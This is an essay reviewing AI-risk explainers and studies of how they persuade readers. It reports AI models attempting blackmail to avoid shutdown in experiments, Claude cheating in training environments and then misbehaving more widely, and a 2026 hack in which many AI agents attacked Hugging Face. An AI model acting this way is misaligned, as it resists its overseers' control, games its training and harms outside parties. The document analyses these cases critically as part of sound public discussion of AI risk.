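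"The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. At about 20,000 words, it is nearly as long as Urban's posts, but Lubin, who writes a newsletter on AI safety, recommends it as the best single resource even for people who have never thought about the subject.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear in one country in about 2027. A national security adviser would worry about five things: what these people want, whether terrorists could use them, whether a dictator could, what they would do to the economy, and what nobody has thought of. This introduces the whole subject well, but someone who asked about losing control of AI will find most of the answer in the first part, and the other four may make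 it harder to remember.

Amodei's argument about control is also unusual. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, which he thinks mistakes a vague conceptual argument for proof. He worries instead that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training data, and that some of these may be strange, persistent and destructive. For instance, an AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players. This argument depends less on instrumental convergence, so it may appeal to readers who find that idea too neat. But newcomers who read nothing else will see instrumental convergence presented mainly as a mistake made by pessimists.

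Amodei knows things that most writers don't, but he also stands to gain a lot from what readers conclude. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei was sincere but called the essay as much a marketing message as a call to action. Kahn also noted how often Amodei credits the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for Claude with reducing the risks. Amodei calls the money in AI a trap, and Quartz, which was harsher than Kahn, replied that he is "standing in it, collecting revenue".

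Amodei's reports of Claude behaving badly are fairly credible, since they hardly flatter his company's product. His view on slowing down needs more caution. He calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on. He may be right, but his company is racing to build AI and needs this argument to justify doing so. Linch treats an international slowdown or pause as a real possibility. Anyone who sends Amodei's essay should say who wrote it and add that others disagree with him about slowing down.

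### Real events in place of stories

Urban had to invent Turry because no real AI had done anything comparable, but writers now have plenty of real cases. *The case for AI safety* (Feifan, 2026) opens with one from May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem on which nobody had made progress since 1946. This example quickly persuades a reader that AI is capable, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

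The newer explainers' examples of misbehaviour are more relevant but need more explanation. Linch writes that almost all leading models will, in many situations, attempt blackmail to avoid shutdown. Amodei adds that the employees Claude blackmailed in Anthropic's experiment were fictional, and that it did so only sometimes. A sceptic who learns these details only later may feel misled.

Critics also say that such experiments entrap the model by putting it in a situation that logically leads to bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. His best evidence is an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments, where researchers told Claude not to cheat but left it able to. Claude cheated, then seemed to decide that it was a bad person and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to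 cheat whenever it could, and explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

The 2026 hack by about a thousand AI agents is harder to dismiss as contrived, because the organisation they attacked was real. It shows a newcomer that AI agents can work together outside the laboratory on something their makers never wanted. It doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or meant to hurt anyone, and it can't show what a far more capable system would do. A reader still needs an argument for that, and Alexander's digits-of-pi example explains better than any incident why a system might resist shutdown.

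### Whether to send the other side

All of these writers think the risk is serious, although Amodei also argues against pessimists. AISafety.info lists counterarguments in a separate document, which a newcomer may never open.

The usual choice for the other side is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They expect AI's effects to take decades because building applications and getting people to adopt them is slower than improving AI methods. The essay's outline, reproduced in a post by Stephens with the same title, describes superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence could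 do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid progress in AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply attributes the main disagreement to self-improvement. The project's members expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what it can't do no longer matter. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

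Sending both sides is fairer, and an official who is about to make policy should read both. But it gives a friend more than one thing to read, and *AI as Normal Technology* alone is 15,000 to 18,000 words long. Even Aalborg University assigns its students only Parts I and IV, about 6,500 words on the speed of change and on policy.

This pair of essays also makes the disagreement look mostly about speed. An AI that took thirty years to surpass people could still have goals that nobody intended, but a newcomer could easily conclude from these essays that slow progress means no danger. Part III, which Aalborg leaves out, would be a better sceptical view of AI risk to send, because Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misalignment there.

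## What happens when explainers are tested on readers?

Nobody seems to have tested the explainers by Urban, Alexander and Piper against one another on readers. Since 2022, researchers and campaigners have run about a dozen narrower tests, using news articles, talks, single arguments and headlines. Most measured how worried people became or which piece they liked. Hardly any checked whether readers could explain the argument afterwards, which is the main purpose of an explainer.

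### What machine-learning researchers like

Gates and Burns's finding that machine-learning researchers prefer technical pieces comes from a small pilot study in 2022. About 28 researchers who had published at a leading conference the year before went through the same eight pieces and rated each out of 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, scored highest on all three. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith did worst overall, although people in effective altruism think highly of both. The researchers often complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted more evidence.

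Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment or existential risk (the risk of extinction or something as bad), which may have helped them win. People find it easier to agree with a piece that makes fewer controversial claims, and one commenter pointed out that something with nothing about AI risk in it could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would at least learn the basic arguments from Gates's own talk, which was also among the eight. Gates and Burns didn't ask how much each piece had changed anyone's mind, so their ratings can't settle this.

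The author's standing may also have affected the ratings. The same claim can sound deep from a respected colleague but speculative from a stranger, and a commenter wanted the study repeated with the names swapped. Gates agreed that standing mattered, but Gates's talk came close behind Steinhardt in the ratings even though Gates isn't an AI researcher. The participants knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, which may have raised the talk's ratings, though they seemed happy to criticise it.

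*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a more direct test of persuasion. The 111 AI experts rated nine statements, such as that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts for less than five minutes. Three were warnings: one by Stuart Russell about alignment, an older one by Bill Joy about technology in general, and a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control was a WIRED article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but there was no significant difference between the readings, even between the warnings and the WIRED article.

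The readings may still have differed in quality. Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and 24 of the 111 participants had dropped out by the end of the reading. That left about 22 people per text, too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference. The low participation and the dropouts are also reasons to be cautious about sending a professor Urban's 23,000 words.

The experts found Russell's text the most plausible. One expert objected to a reading's projections of rapid progress, comparing them to Kurzweil's habit of extending trends until computers match the brain. Urban opens with Kurzweil's trends, so this expert would probably have objected early on to his explainer too.

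### Asking the same question twice

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of such risks, ran a much larger test in December 2022. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people in groups of 50, and each group read an article or watched a video. Before and after, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of them ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

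The study surveyed people before and after they read an article about AI, with no comparison group. People asked about threats to humanity will naturally mention AI more after reading about it. The percentages also leave out anyone who ranked AI lower the second time.

In AI Impacts' 2024 poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment before and after reading one short argument. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by only about 1.3%.

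The pollsters also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that they may just have agreed with it about music. The dummy did poorly at raising estimates, so a reader's rating of an argument is a bad guide to its effect on their beliefs. This is another reason to be careful with Gates and Burns's rankings, though AI Impacts itself calls the poll "small and scrappy".

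In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. An article in The Economist did best, with 52% of its readers ranking AI higher or newly mentioning it. Yudkowsky's article in Time and items from CNBC and CNN each scored 48%, and two from Fox News scored about 30%. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the top four outlets, compared with 55% and 62% for the Fox items.

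With 50 people in a group, the margin of error on each of these figures is about 13 or 14 percentage points either way. The gap between The Economist and CNN is therefore not evidence of a real difference, and the gap between The Economist and Fox is only weak evidence of one. By the usual standards, a study would need nearly 400 readers per explainer to reliably distinguish one that moves 40% of people from one that moves 50%.

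Trust in the outlet can't be the whole explanation either. Time published two of the seven items. Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 percentage points, the most of any item, but Barten and Yampolskiy's raised it by only about 4. The Observatory also recruited its participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. According to a commenter, its users lean liberal. A regular Fox viewer might trust a Fox article more than one in The Economist.

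Longer articles tended to do better, although a Washington Post article did much worse than a Salon article of similar length. This pattern may not hold for Urban's long article when it is sent to a friend, because the participants were paid and a friend can close the tab after five minutes.

In the first study, videos raised estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. A CNN clip seems to have done especially well, and commenters disagreed about whether to credit Stephen Hawking's appearance or James Barrat's smooth delivery. The clips and articles differed in content as well as format, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the format. A fair test would present the same script as a video and as text.

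Live events raise the same problems. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, from Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of the 89 people, about half the audience, who filled in surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

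Of the fifteen people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine (60%) raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. It makes sense that newcomers would change their estimates most, since they have the most to learn. However, these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Only one person in the sample had heard nothing about the subject.

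The most impressive result comes from a pilot study by Noah Wilson, which has one of the weakest designs. Its 100 readers each spent about three minutes on one of four short texts, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, who had already heard months of talk about AI risk. The study had no control group, and Wilson asked readers how the text had changed their views but asked them nothing beforehand.

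Wilson also misreads an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. That number measures how much the four texts differed from one another. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of literal-minded goals and instrumental convergence scored lowest, but the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant.

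### Fear, hope and jobs

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts from harms such as bias and misinformation, as people who worry about present-day AI often claim. Their three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, are the largest and most careful study of the subject so far. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

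The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe throughout. A sender can therefore worry less that an explainer about existential risk will reduce concern about present harms, although five headlines are very different from a full explainer.

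Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared different tones by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles: a frightening one, a hopeful one about ways to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Nine percent of its readers called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found that article less credible, which cancelled some of the effect.

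The hopeful article won slightly more support for regulation, though this could be chance. Both the frightening and hopeful articles made people a little keener to read and talk about the subject, which is probably what someone sending an explainer wants. There was only one article for each tone, so other features of the articles could explain the differences. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

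Frightening material may also change views other than the intended ones. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the central question for an explainer of AI risk.

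The packet was a side test in a study of humanlike language. In the main experiment, 718 people read texts that described how AI systems "think", or drier versions of the same texts, and the wording made little or no difference to their views. The texts were neutral introductions to AI, so humanlike wording might have a different effect in a warning. Still, replacing "AI will want to survive" with something more accurate probably wouldn't make an explainer much less persuasive.

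Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend talking about topics other than extinction. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, four at a time, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. They suggest existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

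Several of these researchers work in campaigning or advocacy, and their question suits a campaign. A theme that comes last in a forced ranking can still persuade people. And a message about jobs won't answer a friend who asks why anyone thinks AI could cause human extinction.

In July and August, a messaging firm tested scripts on groups of conservatives and liberals (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

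For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of that summer's hack, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the hack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering. The firm recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing the hack, and only then turning to future catastrophes.

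The firm doesn't say how many people took part, and it changed other things between rounds, such as admitting in the second script that the subject sounds like science fiction. But AI Impacts had also found that an appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments it tested. That appeal included a risk figure of about 5%, and the average participant had started at 24%, so it may have persuaded some people to worry less.

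### Whether to choose what convinces

Suppose a good study showed that one explainer convinces far more readers than the others. People disagree about whether that would be a reason to send it. In the discussion of Gates and Burns's results, one commenter proposed starting with ideas that fit easily into a reader's existing views and letting the reader think about what they imply. Another found this frightening because the technique would work equally well for a false conclusion. That commenter wanted people to choose arguments because they are true.

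The first commenter replied that they had never suggested saying anything untrue, and that sceptics were welcome to use the same approach on them. They expected the truest arguments to win if everyone did this. Someone else added that a writer can fit the topic, tone and timing to the reader without misleading anyone.

Andrew Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 newsletter, criticises organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI. Ng, a computer scientist who founded an AI education company, respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He asks whether a group holds a consistent position or just promotes whichever concern will sway people at the moment.

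Ng wants fewer limits on AI development, but this is a reasonable test. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to failing it, since they take extinction seriously but recommend other subjects mainly because those subjects move people. The script from Engagious also begins with jobs, but it does better because it goes on to say openly that AI acting by itself could threaten humanity.

The defence of fitting a piece to its reader seems right in simple cases. A sender who follows Gates's advice and picks a technical piece for an engineer deceives nobody. It is harder to judge what a sender may leave out. In the AI Impacts poll, arguments about human activity getting out of hand raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents, so a sender who cared only about persuasion might drop the disputed step about unintended goals.

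Such a sender would also drop the counterarguments. In the first round of the poll, each argument had counterarguments listed under it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Readers of the shorter version would think the question is more settled than it is, even if every sentence were true. One commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, much as Alexander answers objections in the FAQ. AI Impacts didn't try this, so nobody knows whether readers would have raised or lowered their estimates.
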